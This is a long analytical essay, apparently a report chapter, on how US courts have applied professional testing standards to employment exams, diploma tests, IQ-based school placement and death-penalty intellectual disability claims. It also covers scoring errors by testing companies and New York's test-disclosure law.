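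For the last point, the Court cited the 1966 edition of the Standards, which called it "essential" to study people in the same situation as those who will take the test. The federal government's EEOC brief, *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody*, had argued that the study fell short of professionally accepted standards and would not have shown the tests to be job-related in any event.

These were ordinary faults of research design, and a specialist reviewing the tests for Buros might have found most of them. But a bad review would only have embarrassed the test's publisher. The Court also decided that workers could receive back pay, which EBSCO's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* lists among the main results of the case. An employer could owe back pay even if it had acted in good faith, so a careless validation study could now cost it far more than a careful one.

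### Looser proof in Washington v. Davis

The Supreme Court accepted much weaker evidence a year later. Two Black applicants had sued over Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test that the Washington, DC, police used to select recruits. Black applicants failed it at about four times the rate of white applicants. Title VII did not cover the department when the case began, so the applicants relied on the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution and that the applicants would have had to prove a discriminatory purpose. The majority reasoned that otherwise people could challenge many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on one race than another.

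The justices then considered whether Test 21 was job-related anyway, under standards similar to those of Title VII. A federal researcher had found that scores on the test correlated with recruits' average marks at the police academy. The majority accepted this correlation as sufficient, without evidence that either the test scores or the academy marks predicted performance in police work. In a footnote, it cited three ways to validate a test from the 1966 Standards and concluded from these that no single method was correct.

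Justice William Brennan objected that the academy's exams were not in the court record, so nobody could check whether they measured what the course taught, or whether the course taught what officers needed. Every recruit eventually passed, with extra help if necessary. The study had found that Test 21 predicted the job performance of white officers but not of Black officers. Even the Civil Service Commission, which had developed the test, told the Court that the evidence was incomplete and asked for further hearings.

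Brennan had the better argument on testing grounds. People who read well tend to do well on written exams, so a reading test and an academy exam could correlate even if neither had much to do with policing. The majority cited the profession's testing standards but required less proof than the profession did. Brennan wrote in his dissent that APA's division of industrial psychologists accepted academy marks as evidence of a test's validity only if the marks reflected mastery of the course and the course covered material important to the job.

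### Guardians and a legal test for content validity

On June 30, 1979, New York City gave a police entrance exam to 36,797 people. The city had prepared carefully by the standards of earlier cases. Staff interviewed 49 officers and 49 supervisors, listed 42 tasks, and had 2,600 officers rate each one. Panels of officers then identified five abilities the tasks required, from recalling facts to human relations. The city used the ratings to decide how many of the exam's 100 questions should test each ability.

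About 46% of white candidates passed the exam, compared with 17% of Black and 20.5% of Hispanic candidates. Associations of Black and Hispanic officers sued. In *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Serv. Comm'n* (1980), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, drew five requirements from the Uniform Guidelines. An exam with a disparate impact has to meet them if the employer relies on evidence about the exam's content to justify it.

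| Requirement | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| A suitable analysis of the job | Adequate, although four of the five panels reused the first panel's list of abilities |
| Reasonable competence in building the test | Weak: officers wrote the questions, often without seeing the job analysis, and nobody tried the questions out |
| Content related to the job | Met: officers have to remember facts, fill out forms and apply rules |
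| Content representative of the job | Barely met: 30 questions on human relations mostly tested whether candidates could apply written instructions |
| Scoring that selects people likely to do the job better | Not met |

The court decided the case on how the city scored the exam. The city expected to hire 4,000 officers and thought that one in three people who passed the exam would get through the remaining checks. It therefore set the pass mark at 94, the 12,000th highest score, and planned to hire in order of score. At each score from 92 to 97 there were more than 2,000 people, so a single question could move someone past thousands of others or from a fail to a pass.

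The judges estimated the error in these scores from the number of questions. Their figures match a simple formula for a 100-question test:

standard error = √(score × (100 − score) / 100)

For a score of 94, the standard error is √(94 × 6 / 100), or about 2.4 points. Two standard errors on either side gave the judges a range of roughly 89 to 99, which included almost everyone who had passed and thousands who had failed. The judges probably understated the problem, because they used this range to predict a candidate's score on another attempt. Both attempts contain error, so the range should have been wider. They also suggested using 200 questions, which would have reduced the standard error at the same level of performance to about 1.7 percentage points.

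The Guidelines do not explicitly mention reliability, so the judges took this requirement from the Standards, which treat it as being as basic as validity. The city had offered no evidence of reliability. The court wanted a good reason to believe that a candidate who scored 97 would make a better officer than one who scored 96, though it did not ban hiring by rank or require perfect scores. A pass mark also needed a basis other than the number of vacancies, such as a professional estimate of the ability required.

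Elsewhere the judges refused to follow the profession strictly. Under the Guidelines, an employer could rely on a test's content only if the test measured specific knowledge or abilities that employees would not learn in training. A police department would find this almost impossible, because the academy teaches the specific skills and the Guidelines treat broad qualities such as judgment as constructs, which require much stronger evidence. The Second Circuit instead placed abilities on a continuum, from filling out forms to exercising judgment, and required stronger evidence for more abstract abilities. Five years later, the 1985 edition of the Standards also moved away from treating the types of validity as separate.

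The trial judge had ordered the city to validate its next exam under the Guidelines and in line with the Standards. The appeals court struck out this requirement because Congress had chosen to allow professionally developed tests, and the officers' experts had testified that no test could be completely valid except for the simplest work. The court wrote that the Guidelines "are entitled to deference, not obedience." But it upheld an order that the city get the trial judge's approval before using another exam.

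Leaving room for judgment also made tests easier for employers to defend. IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, describes a later dispute over two promotion exams in Buffalo. After the city won on the first exam, it argued that the second was also valid because its developers had designed it to be like the first. The trial judge, who had noted the warning in *Guardians* against applying the Guidelines too rigidly, agreed in 2010 without another trial.

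### Three decades of litigation over a teachers' exam

New York State required public school teachers to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test from 1993 to 2014. White candidates passed at an average rate of 93%, Black candidates at 53% and Latino candidates at 50%, according to figures K-12 Dive reported from the original complaint. A small group of New York City teachers sued the city and state education departments in 1996 over this test and an earlier exam, in a case known as *Gulino*.

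The defendants won the first trial. In 2006 the Second Circuit ordered the trial court to reconsider the case using the requirements in *Guardians*. It also dismissed the state as a defendant because the state did not employ the teachers. The city remained a defendant even though state law had required it to use the exam, since Title VII overrides state laws that require discrimination. In 2012, sixteen years after the teachers sued, a federal judge found that the city had not proved that the exam properly measured teaching ability. In 2015 the same judge ruled against a revised version but upheld a newer literacy test, which showed that an employer could win under these requirements.

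The city had undermined its defense by letting teachers who failed the test keep teaching. It paid them less and denied them benefits, although many were teaching full-time. Duke Power had made a similar mistake when it relied on employees who did satisfactory work without meeting its new requirements. An employer that trusts people to do a job after they fail the test will have trouble arguing that the test measures the minimum ability the job requires.

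The city eventually dropped its appeals. Gothamist reported an estimated maximum cost of about $1.8 billion for 4,700 teachers, more than New York City had ever paid in damages. *At the Cost of $1.8 Billion* (2026), an essay in *Educational Researcher*, reports that the class had grown to more than 5,200 teachers by 2026 and also puts the awards at about $1.8 billion, an average of roughly $350,000 each.

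A penalty of this size should make any employer want to see a validation study before adopting a test, although New York taxpayers paid it long after the decisions that caused it. The state that required the exam was no longer a defendant, and the teachers had not sued the company that developed it. Some of the teachers had spent most of their careers on lower pay. Those who failed and left the profession early may have lost more than a court could calculate.

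### Ricci and the problem of discarding a test

New Haven tried to avoid this kind of lawsuit by discarding the results of two fire department promotion exams it gave in 2003. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates passed (25 of 43), compared with 32% of Black candidates (6 of 19) and 20% of Hispanic candidates (3 of 15). Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city, claiming that discarding the results was intentional discrimination.

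In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The majority held that throwing out results because of the race of the people who did well is a decision based on race, which an employer can make only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates met only the first step of such a case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact.

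New Haven did not have that evidence. Its consultants had interviewed firefighters and ridden along with them to learn about the work, but the city never asked for the validation report the consultants were supposed to provide. In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the city had given the written part 60% of the weight because of a union contract, without checking whether this would identify the best officers. She thought the city had good reason to doubt the exams.

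After *Ricci*, an employer has to think about validity before it gives a test. It may still try to reduce disparities when it designs the test, for example by removing difficult language the job doesn't require. Once candidates have their scores, it is much harder to change or discard the results. But the Uniform Guidelines do not require a validity study until a disparity appears. An employer that waits until then may have no evidence to justify either keeping the results or throwing them out.

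### Whether lawsuits improved hiring tests

The most favorable reading is that lawsuits forced employers to find out whether their tests worked. In *Guardians*, the judges called New York's exam a "second generation" test and contrasted it with those in earlier cases. In one earlier case, a company had tested an applicant with four or five math problems that an employee wrote on a sheet of yellow paper. By the end of the 1970s, New York was surveying thousands of officers before writing an exam, partly because it expected to have to defend the exam in court.

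There are two objections to this account. Lawsuits may have rewarded employers for producing paperwork, or driven them away from tests altogether.

The cases contain plenty of evidence for the paperwork objection. Albemarle commissioned its study for the trial. New York produced an elaborate job analysis, then let officers who hadn't seen it write many of the questions. In 2009 a federal judge quoted the *Guardians* remark that the officers were "amateurs in the art of test construction" in a case about firefighter exams the city had given in 1999 and 2002, about two decades after *Guardians*. Malos reviewed federal cases on job analysis and validation to identify the practices that tend to survive judicial scrutiny. His advice is useful to employers, but those practices do not always help select better workers.

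Justice Harry Blackmun had raised a version of the other objection in *Albemarle*, warning that applying the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly would leave employers to choose between an impossibly expensive study and hiring by quota. In 1981 the federal government settled a lawsuit by agreeing to abandon the exam it used to fill more than 100 kinds of professional and administrative jobs, although its own researchers had evidence that the exam predicted performance. Agencies turned to other methods, including one that let them hire college graduates with high grades without an exam.

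In the early 1980s, the US Employment Service, which supported state job agencies, kept its general aptitude test but began comparing applicants only with others of the same racial group. This removed the racial disparity without making the test more relevant to a particular job. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991.

Employers could not escape the law by replacing tests with diplomas, because the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement too in *Griggs*. Interviews and supervisors' recommendations gave them more protection until 1988, when the Court allowed disparate-impact claims against subjective decisions in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust*. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust Brief Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of the bank, had argued that the Uniform Guidelines and professional standards offered little meaningful help in judging many subjective criteria. That was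 a fair description of the problem, but the same difficulty shows why an employer worried about lawsuits might have preferred an interview to a test. An interview often leaves no numerical record for an opposing expert to analyze, as a test does.

None of this measures how employers as a whole responded. The court records mostly describe employers with large applicant pools and a large enough disparity for someone to sue, many of them governments. A better comparison would follow similar employers with different legal risks and record whether they kept their tests and how well their new employees performed. It is reasonable to conclude that litigation made some employers do research they would otherwise have skipped, but without such a comparison, it is much less certain whether the average hiring decision improved.

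### What a court can do, and the tests it never sees

No professional body in American testing has power over employers comparable to a court's. A court can order an employer to produce documents and make its managers testify under oath, whereas COTAN cannot rate a test if the developer refuses to hand over its materials. Evidence obtained through the courts revealed that New York's panels had reused one another's work and that the city had based its pass mark on vacancies. A court can also ban a test, order back pay, and require an employer to get approval for its next exam.

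A judge can use these powers only if someone brings a suitable case. A disparate-impact claim requires a test with unequal results across groups, so an employer that hired by scores on a worthless test would not be liable under such a claim if every group scored equally. Title VII doesn't cover employers with fewer than 15 employees, and a somewhat larger company may hire too few people to distinguish a gap between groups from chance. A rejected applicant seldom knows how others scored, and may not think the lost job is worth years of litigation.

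Title VII probably wouldn't cover the electrician licensing exam either, because it applies mainly to employers, and most courts have held that a licensing board does not employ the people it licenses. Suppose a skilled electrician fails because the questions are in unnecessarily dense English. If a contractor had used the same exam for hiring, the electrician could have demanded proof that it was job-related. The electrician could try a constitutional claim against the board, but under *Washington v. Davis*, a claim of racial discrimination would require proof that the board intended to discriminate.

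## How courts used the standards in school and death penalty cases

Students and prisoners who challenge a test can rely on the Constitution, but usually not on the employment laws that protect job applicants. A student can use the due process clause. Federal courts have held that a state gives students a form of property when it makes them attend school and promises a diploma to those who finish, so it may not withhold the diploma unfairly. A defendant facing execution can use the ban on cruel and unusual punishments. In both kinds of case, judges have had to decide which parts of good testing practice the law requires.

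### Florida's diploma test

In 1978 Florida made passing a functional literacy test a requirement for a high school diploma. The test covered 24 everyday skills, such as reading a map, filling out a form and working out sales tax. In the first round, in fall 1977, 78% of Black students had failed at least one part, compared with 25% of white students. By May 1979, after two more rounds, about 20% of Black seniors and 1.9% of white seniors still hadn't passed.

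Ten Black students from Hillsborough County had sued by then, according to the Florida Department of Education's *History of Florida's Statewide Assessment Program*. George Carr, the federal trial judge, ruled in 1979 that the state had given students too little notice. He barred the state from withholding diplomas over the test until the 1982–83 school year, which gave schools four years to prepare students.

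The federal appeals court that then covered Florida added a condition in *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981). Judge Peter Fay wrote that the state could not deny anyone a diploma until it had proved that the test covered what schools actually taught. Carr had already found that the test was a good measure of what students should know. But a student could fail a well-written question on interest rates because no teacher had covered the subject, and the state had not tried to find out whether that was happening.

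The Florida decision quickly affected other cases. In *Anderson v. Banks*, Edenfield (1982) recalled that he had been inclined to uphold a Georgia school district's exit exam until that ruling. The Florida court had also required evidence that a graduation test covers only what students have had the opportunity to learn, four years before the 1985 edition of the Standards called for it.

### The proof that satisfied the court

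Florida hired a consulting firm, IOX Assessment Associates, to find out whether its schools taught the 24 skills. Carr's 1983 opinion in *Debra P. v. Turlington* describes the four parts of the study:

- An anonymous survey of every teacher in the state, who had to answer for each skill whether they had taught it, and whether they had taught it well enough for a student to master it.
- Reports from all the school districts on when they taught each skill, which materials they used and how they helped students who failed.
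- Two-day visits to each district by teams of three educators, who interviewed staff and checked the reports.
- A survey of eleventh graders, who said whether they had learned in school how to answer each type of question.

The state calculated from the teachers' answers that students had an average of 2.7 opportunities to master the skills. W. James Popham, the firm's president, testified that one opportunity was enough.

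The students' experts, Robert Linn and Robert Calfee, found serious weaknesses in this evidence. Linn pointed out that the survey covered one school year, though a senior had been in school for twelve. He thought its wording encouraged teachers to say yes, and nobody had observed lessons to check their answers. Calfee found that teachers in low-scoring districts reported teaching fewer of the skills, which is what one would expect if some students were failing because they had not been taught those skills.

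Some students could also have had no opportunity at all despite the average of 2.7. If opportunities were distributed randomly around that average, about 7% of students would have had none for a given skill. Only 2.77% of the class of 1983 had yet to pass the mathematics part in October 1982, so the average did not rule out that these were the students the schools had failed to teach.

Carr upheld the test anyway. He reasoned that without a videotape of every student's time at school, no state could prove what each of more than 100,000 seniors had learned. He considered it enough that the official curriculum included the skills and most teachers recognized that they should teach them. He gave even more weight to the five chances students had to pass and the remedial help they could get. He also found that past segregation had not caused the racial gap in failure rates, since Black and white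 members of the class of 1983 had used the same textbooks and curriculum throughout school.

Carr admitted that he had to settle "not only a legal argument but also a professional dispute." Popham had led the side in favor of such tests at a national symposium in 1980, and both students' experts had been on the other side. Carr held the test to the Constitution's minimum requirements, which were lower than a careful researcher would have wanted. An appeals court upheld his decision in 1984. By then, at least 19 states had a similar test, according to *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Florida High-School Graduation Test* (Walton, 1984).

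The protection has stayed narrow. According to Education Week's *Law & Courts* (2001), Louisiana parents challenged a test that decided whether children moved up a grade, and a federal appeals court ruled that promotion, unlike a diploma, was not a form of property.

### Texas and the rule against relying on one score

Texas also required students to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills to graduate. Two Mexican American organizations and several students sued, and Judge Edward Prado upheld the test in *GI Forum Image De Tejas v. Texas Educ. Agency* (2000). He regarded *Debra P.* as the only controlling case that directly addressed the issue. He found that Texas met the requirement from that case because the test followed the state curriculum and students had a reasonable chance to learn the material.

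The experts disagreed about whether Texas was following the Standards. Under Standard 8.12 of the 1985 edition, a school should not automatically use a single test score to make a decision with a major impact on a student. Walter Haney, an education professor at Boston College who testified for the students, argued that Texas was doing this, because a student with good grades who failed the test got no diploma. Susan Phillips, a lawyer and measurement specialist who testified for the state, replied that students had several chances to pass and also had to complete their courses.

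Both readings have some merit. Students had at least eight attempts before graduation, which almost eliminates the risk that a student will lose a diploma through random error. If errors are independent, a student whose true score is exactly at the pass mark has a 0.4% chance of failing all eight times. But retakes don't help a student who knows the material and consistently does badly on standardized tests. Grades could show what that student knows, but under the Texas rule they could not make up for a failed test.

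Prado asked whether Texas had departed substantially from accepted professional norms, without deciding which reading was better. Educators and test designers had testified that it had not. He accepted that the gap in pass rates between groups was large enough to need an explanation, but concluded that it came from differences in students' preparation, not flaws in the test.

The students also presented evidence that some schools had reduced minority students' education to drilling for the test. Specialists who count consequences as part of validity would have considered this evidence central. Prado held that the matter was not a proper subject for him to review. He had noted that courts lack "the expertise, or the mandate of the electorate" to justify unwarranted intrusion into the curriculum. The students had also sued under the federal disparate-impact regulations, but in 2001 the Supreme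 Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them.

### Two judges and the same IQ tests

California used IQ scores to help decide which children belonged in classes for the "educable mentally retarded," the official term at the time. In the 1968–69 school year, Black children were about 9% of the state's pupils but 27% of those in these classes. The classes taught basic skills for daily life and did not prepare children to return to regular classes.

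In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham barred the state from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes without his approval. The state had argued that IQ scores predicted how well children did in school. Peckham thought this was the wrong kind of evidence, because an employer may turn away someone who will probably do the job badly, but a school is supposed to help a child who will probably struggle. He wanted evidence that the tests identified Black children who belonged in these classes, and the state had none. Education Week's *Court Finds I.Q. Tests Racially Biased for Black Pupils' Placement* (1984) reports that an appeals court largely upheld the ban but rejected Peckham's finding that the state superintendent had discriminated on purpose.

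Judge John Grady in Chicago reached the opposite conclusion in *PASE v. Hannon* (1980). Black children were 62% of the city's pupils and 82% of those in similar classes, and the schools used the same tests, including versions of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet scales. Grady had read Peckham's decision and was not persuaded. He thought nobody could judge whether the tests were biased without looking at the questions, so he went through them one by one and printed them in his opinion with the correct answers. He found one suspect question on the Stanford-Binet and eight on the Wechsler tests. He concluded that so few questions were unlikely to put a child in the wrong class, especially since psychologists also considered other evidence.

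Reading a question, as Grady did, is a poor way to find out whether it is biased. Critics of the Wechsler test often cited as biased a question about what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight, because they thought some Black children learned to hit back. In 1979, the psychologist Frank Miele compared children's answers and found that this question was relatively easier for Black children than for white children. A question that looks harmless can also show differential item functioning, which a judge can't detect without data on children's answers.

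Peckham asked for the right kind of evidence about placement, since validity depends on how a school uses the scores. His finding of cultural bias was weaker because it relied heavily on the gap in average scores, which is only a reason to investigate, and on the lack of a convincing alternative explanation. In 1986 he extended his ban to all special education placements, so schools could not give a Black child an IQ test to help diagnose a learning disability, even if the child's parents asked. Some Black parents sued, and he withdrew the extension in 1992.

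The two judges disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Grady asked whether the tests contained biased items, while Peckham asked whether a low score justified putting a child in a class they were unlikely to leave. A test with no biased items could still fail Peckham's requirement. Neither judge was trained to choose between these questions, and the law didn't specify which one to answer.

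### A score of 71 and a cutoff of 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred states from executing people with an intellectual disability, but left the states to define the disability. The usual definition has three parts: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and evidence of both before the age of 18. States generally set the cutoff for the first part at an IQ of about 70, which is two standard deviations (30 points) below the average of 100.

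Florida treated an IQ score of 70 as a strict cutoff. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row there, had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80, so the Florida courts rejected his claim of intellectual disability without weighing the evidence of how he functioned in daily life.

Suppose a defendant scores 71 on a test with a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 3 points. The 68% band around that score is 68 to 74, and the 95% band is about 65 to 77. Both include 70. A defendant whose true score is 70 would score 71 or higher about 37% of the time, so a strict limit of 70 would exclude more than a third of such defendants because of random error on one test.

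But a score of 71 does not prove that the defendant's true score is 70 or below. If all true scores were equally common, the chance that it is would be about 37%. The chance falls to about 23% when we account for more people having true scores in the low 70s than in the high 60s. Either figure is too low for a defendant who has no other evidence and must show that a disability is more likely than not.

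The Supreme Court's decision in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) fits these numbers well. The justices held 5–4 that a state must take the SEM into account. If the band around a score reaches 70, the defendant must have a chance to present other evidence, including difficulties with everyday skills, but does not automatically win. The Standards already contained this principle. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court added that judges could not ignore the lower part of the band on the grounds that a defendant may have been depressed or made little effort on the day of the test.

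### Five scores in *Hamm v. Smith*

Neither decision explained what courts should do when a person has several scores. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of a 1997 murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 over about 35 years. The lowest score had an SEM of 3, so the band around it reached down to 69. A federal trial judge called it a close case, considered Smith's school record and daily life as well as the scores, and found him intellectually disabled. The judge acknowledged that the decision depended largely on which expert to believe.

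In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider how courts should assess several scores together. It heard arguments in December 2025 but dismissed the case on May 21, 2026, without answering the question. The 5–4 dismissal left the lower court's ruling in place, so Alabama cannot execute Smith, according to News From The States' *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026).

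Alabama offered the justices several ways to combine the scores. The table applies them to Smith's scores, along with the rule that an appeals court seemed to use in 2023 and later disowned. The calculations use an assumed SEM of 3 for every test and an assumed correlation of 0.85 between any two tests.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Range where all five 95% bands overlap | 72 to 78 |
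| Composite score | about 73 |
| Lower end of the band around the lowest score (2023 rule) | 69 |

A composite score compares a person's total on all the tests with other people's totals. Here it is lower than the average of the person's scores because few people score this low on every test. If the tests' errors were independent, the composite's 95% band would run from just above 70 to about 76, so slightly different assumptions could lower the bottom of the band to the cutoff.

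Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the dissenters, wanted the Court to tell judges to use a sound method such as a composite or a median. He was right that the 2023 rule was indefensible. Under that rule, someone with a true IQ of 78 who took five tests with an SEM of 3 would have about a 22% chance of at least one score whose error band reached 70, and the chance would rise with each additional test.

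Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, defended the dismissal. No expert at the trial, including the state's own, had used any of Alabama's methods, and no lower court had ruled on which was best. She also defended the trial judge's approach of weighing all the evidence, which APA had told the Court was fully consistent with its clinical principles.

Both opinions contain doubtful statistics. Alito argued that a person's higher scores are probably more accurate, because anxiety or lack of effort lowers a score and nothing raises it. But he also assumed that scores form a bell curve around a person's true IQ, which would make half of them too high. Practice and outdated norms can also raise scores. Sotomayor quoted a disability association's claim that when a person has several low scores, regression to the mean makes the true score likely to be even lower. A composite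 of several low scores can be lower than their average, but regression to the mean means that, in the general population, a person who scores 71 probably has a true score slightly closer to 100.

The justices also disagreed about what courts should measure, a disagreement that a better formula for combining scores would not settle. Alito thought courts should reject a claim once a sound method puts the defendant's IQ above 70. Sotomayor, following clinical practice, treated IQ as one part of a broader judgment about intellectual functioning.

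States can therefore keep very different rules. Oklahoma law rules out intellectual disability if any IQ score is above 75 (Tymkovich, 2026). In August 2026, in *Fuston v. Quick*, a federal appeals court let an Oklahoma death sentence stand because the defendant had one score of 81, although other scores were below 75. Under Oklahoma's rule, someone with a true IQ of 70 who took five tests with an SEM of 3 would have about an 11% chance of losing the claim through random error alone.

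Expert agreement that a prisoner is ineligible for execution may not be enough to prevent it. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner whom experts for both sides had found ineligible, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*. The justices have since heard a case on whether another Texas prisoner can bring a new claim under revised diagnostic standards, according to Law360's *Justices Hear Texas Challenge Of 'Unavailable' Habeas Claim*.

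### Which testing questions judges can settle

Courts have been most reliable on notice, coverage and measurement error. A judge can establish when a state announced a test and when students had to pass it. Comparing a list of skills with a curriculum takes more work, but both sides can see the same documents. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is usually in the test manual, and a judge can use simple arithmetic to check whether a band around a score includes the cutoff. These questions are harder when judges need more detail, such as what happened in individual classrooms or how to combine five scores.

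Judges have been much less consistent about bias, consequences and the choice of construct. Peckham and Grady meant different things by a biased test. Peckham considered what happened to children after placement, while Prado declined to consider how the Texas test had affected teaching. *Hamm* left open whether IQ or a broader clinical judgment should define intellectual functioning. The Standards leave much of this to professional judgment, so each side can find a qualified expert to support it. The result may depend on who has the burden of proof, or on how much the judge defers to the state.

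Federal judges can appoint their own experts, and a neutral statistician might have corrected the errors in both *Hamm* opinions. An expert would help much less in a case such as *Larry P.* The expert could estimate how many children a test will place in the wrong class, but someone would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and whether the class should exist.

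## Failures that went uncorrected and proposals for an independent overseer

A court examines a test only after someone challenges it. Most tests never reach a judge, and nobody else has the job of checking them. *Teacher Test Accountability* (Ludlow) points out that no agency or business certifies that a teacher licensing test meets the Standards, and that no law penalizes a company for selling one that doesn't. The best evidence about ordinary tests comes from researchers who went through published reviews and counted what was missing.

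### How much evidence published tests supply

*Sources of Validity Evidence for Educational and Psychological Tests* (Cizek, Koons and Rosenberg, 2007) examined reviews of 283 tests from one edition of the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, the Buros series of independent test reviews, and recorded which kinds of validity evidence they described. About half of the tests had evidence about their content, and about half had correlations with another measure taken at about the same time. Only five tests (1.8%) had evidence about how people arrive at their answers, and only two (0.7%) had evidence about the consequences of testing. The 1999 edition of the Standards, then current, listed both of these kinds among its five sources of validity evidence.

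These figures may miss some studies, because a reviewer with limited space might leave out one that appears in the manual. But the sample makes test publishers look better than they are, because the 283 tests probably didn't include the worst-documented ones, given what Buros declines to review.

A test that lacks one of the five sources of evidence does not always violate the standards, because not every test needs all five. Missing evidence about consequences is easier to excuse than the near absence of research on response processes. Cizek himself would keep consequences separate from validity, and he could take the gap as a sign that the requirement is unworkable. To study response processes, a developer who says a question measures reasoning could ask twenty people to think aloud while they answer it, which costs far less than following employees for years.

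In 2010, Cizek and two other colleagues searched journals and conference programs for research on the consequences of tests and again found almost none. Other researchers later sampled published papers in education, psychology and health and sorted the evidence under the same five headings. Evidence about consequences and response processes was still the rarest. *Toward a Dialogue* (Della-Piana, Gardner and Mayne, 2018) likewise reported little validity evidence for some individual standards on achievement tests. It attributed this partly to how complicated it is to gather the right evidence for a demanding use of scores.

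In the study of 283 tests, the number of kinds of evidence a publisher supplied was more closely related to a favorable review than anything else the researchers examined. Publishers could therefore expect some benefit from doing more research, but for most it was apparently not worth the cost.

### Minnesota's wrong answer key

A scoring error can deny a student a diploma, whereas a missing study may never hurt anyone. In February and April 2000, Minnesota students took a basic-skills mathematics test that they had to pass to graduate. The scoring company, NCS, used the wrong answer key for six questions on one version. Education Week (2000) reported that more than 47,000 students received incorrect scores. The company told 7,930 of them, about one in six, that they had failed when they had passed, and 54 seniors did not get their diplomas.

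Martin Swaden of Mendota Heights uncovered the error when he asked to see the exam his 15-year-old daughter had failed. The state realized in July that the answer key was wrong, five months after the February test and after the graduation ceremonies were over.

The company could have found the mistake with a routine statistical check. On a properly scored question, students who do well on the rest of the test are more likely to get the answer right. If the key is wrong, the computer marks their correct answers as errors, so the relationship weakens or reverses. Six questions showed this pattern on one version but not on another, which should have stood out. Under the 1999 edition, scoring services were already supposed to monitor their errors, report the frequency to clients on request and correct any systematic cause, but Minnesota had no inspector to ask whether NCS was doing so.

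The students sued, and NCS, by then NCS Pearson, settled a few days before the trial, more than two years after the error came to light. Minnesota Public Radio's *Settlement reached in test score lawsuit* put the sum at $7 million, or about $880 for each student whom the company had wrongly failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Testing Firm to Pay for Errors in Scoring* (2002) reported that students who had missed their graduation ceremonies would get up to $16,000, and those who had, for example, gone to summer school would get less. A judge in the case blamed "years of quality control problems" and a culture that emphasized profit and cost-cutting, according to CBS News' *The Trouble With Testing*, but Minnesota still extended the company's contract.

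Five years later the company made another large mistake, giving wrong scores to more than 4,400 students who took the SAT, the college admissions test, in 2005. Two students exposed the problem by asking for their tests to be scored by hand. MPR News' *Proposed $3M settlement for wrong SAT scores* (2007) reported that the company and the College Board, which owns the SAT, offered a $2.85 million settlement, with at least $275 for each student.

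Other companies made similar errors. A press report in the Congressional Record (2001) described one error that sent nearly 9,000 New York City students to summer school by mistake in 1999, and another that cost deserving Kentucky schools $2 million in awards. Boston College researchers Kathleen Rhoades and George Madaus collected such cases in a 2003 report, *Errors in Standardized Tests*. Their counts, as summarized by Galley (2003), rose from one reported error in 1976 to 14 in 1999.

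States gave many more tests in 1999 than in 1976, and newspapers paid more attention to them, so the increase doesn't prove that companies became more careless. The count also includes only errors that somebody noticed and made public, so the true number is unknown. Rhoades told The New York Times that testing companies "don't have to let you in" or answer a researcher's questions. The newspaper described an error in a Massachusetts exam that a student found only because the state had released the questions.

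### New York's disclosure law

New York had tried to make such discoveries possible two decades before Minnesota's error. In 1979, after intensive lobbying by consumer and civil rights groups, the state passed a "truth in testing" law for admissions tests to colleges and professional schools, which took effect in January 1980. New York Education Law's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023) requires the testing organization to give the state every question that counted toward the scores, the accepted answers and the rules for converting raw scores within 30 days of releasing the results. Test takers can get a copy of their own questions and answers. The organization must also submit its studies of the test's validity and fairness, according to an Education Week (1990) report on a challenge to the law.

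Publishers had a serious practical objection to disclosure. Once a question is public, future candidates can memorize the answer, so the developer has to write and try out a new one. In a 1990 lawsuit, the College Board argued that replacing questions took so much time, expertise and money that it gave the SAT only four times a year in New York, compared with six times elsewhere. Education Week (1990) reported that the suit described similar limits on the Graduate Record Examination, for graduate school, and on a test of English for foreign students. The publishers also said forced disclosure violated their copyright.

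The law made some allowance for these problems. It exempted questions in ungraded sections that developers use to put different versions on the same scale. Such questions have to stay secret, because a candidate who had seen them would make a new version look easier than it was. According to the text on the New York State Senate website, the law also lets a publisher withhold versions taken by a combined total of at most 5% of its annual test takers or 5,000 people, whichever is less. For a test with 20,000 candidates a year, the limit would be 1,000.

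FairTest, an advocacy group that criticizes standardized testing, thought the publishers were exaggerating. Its *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* noted that the publishers had earned millions of dollars by selling collections of the disclosed exams. That income would offset some of the cost of new questions for a popular test like the SAT, but much less of it for a specialized exam with few candidates.

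Education Week (1991) reported that the medical colleges' association had never had to comply with the law for its admissions test. The association sued in 1980 and got a temporary injunction, and in 1990 a federal judge ruled that the law conflicted with copyright. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1991. The College Board also kept contesting how much it had to release. In *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* (1995), a federal court required it to disclose up to four versions of the SAT, and the two sides then argued about whether versions with few test takers could count toward the four.

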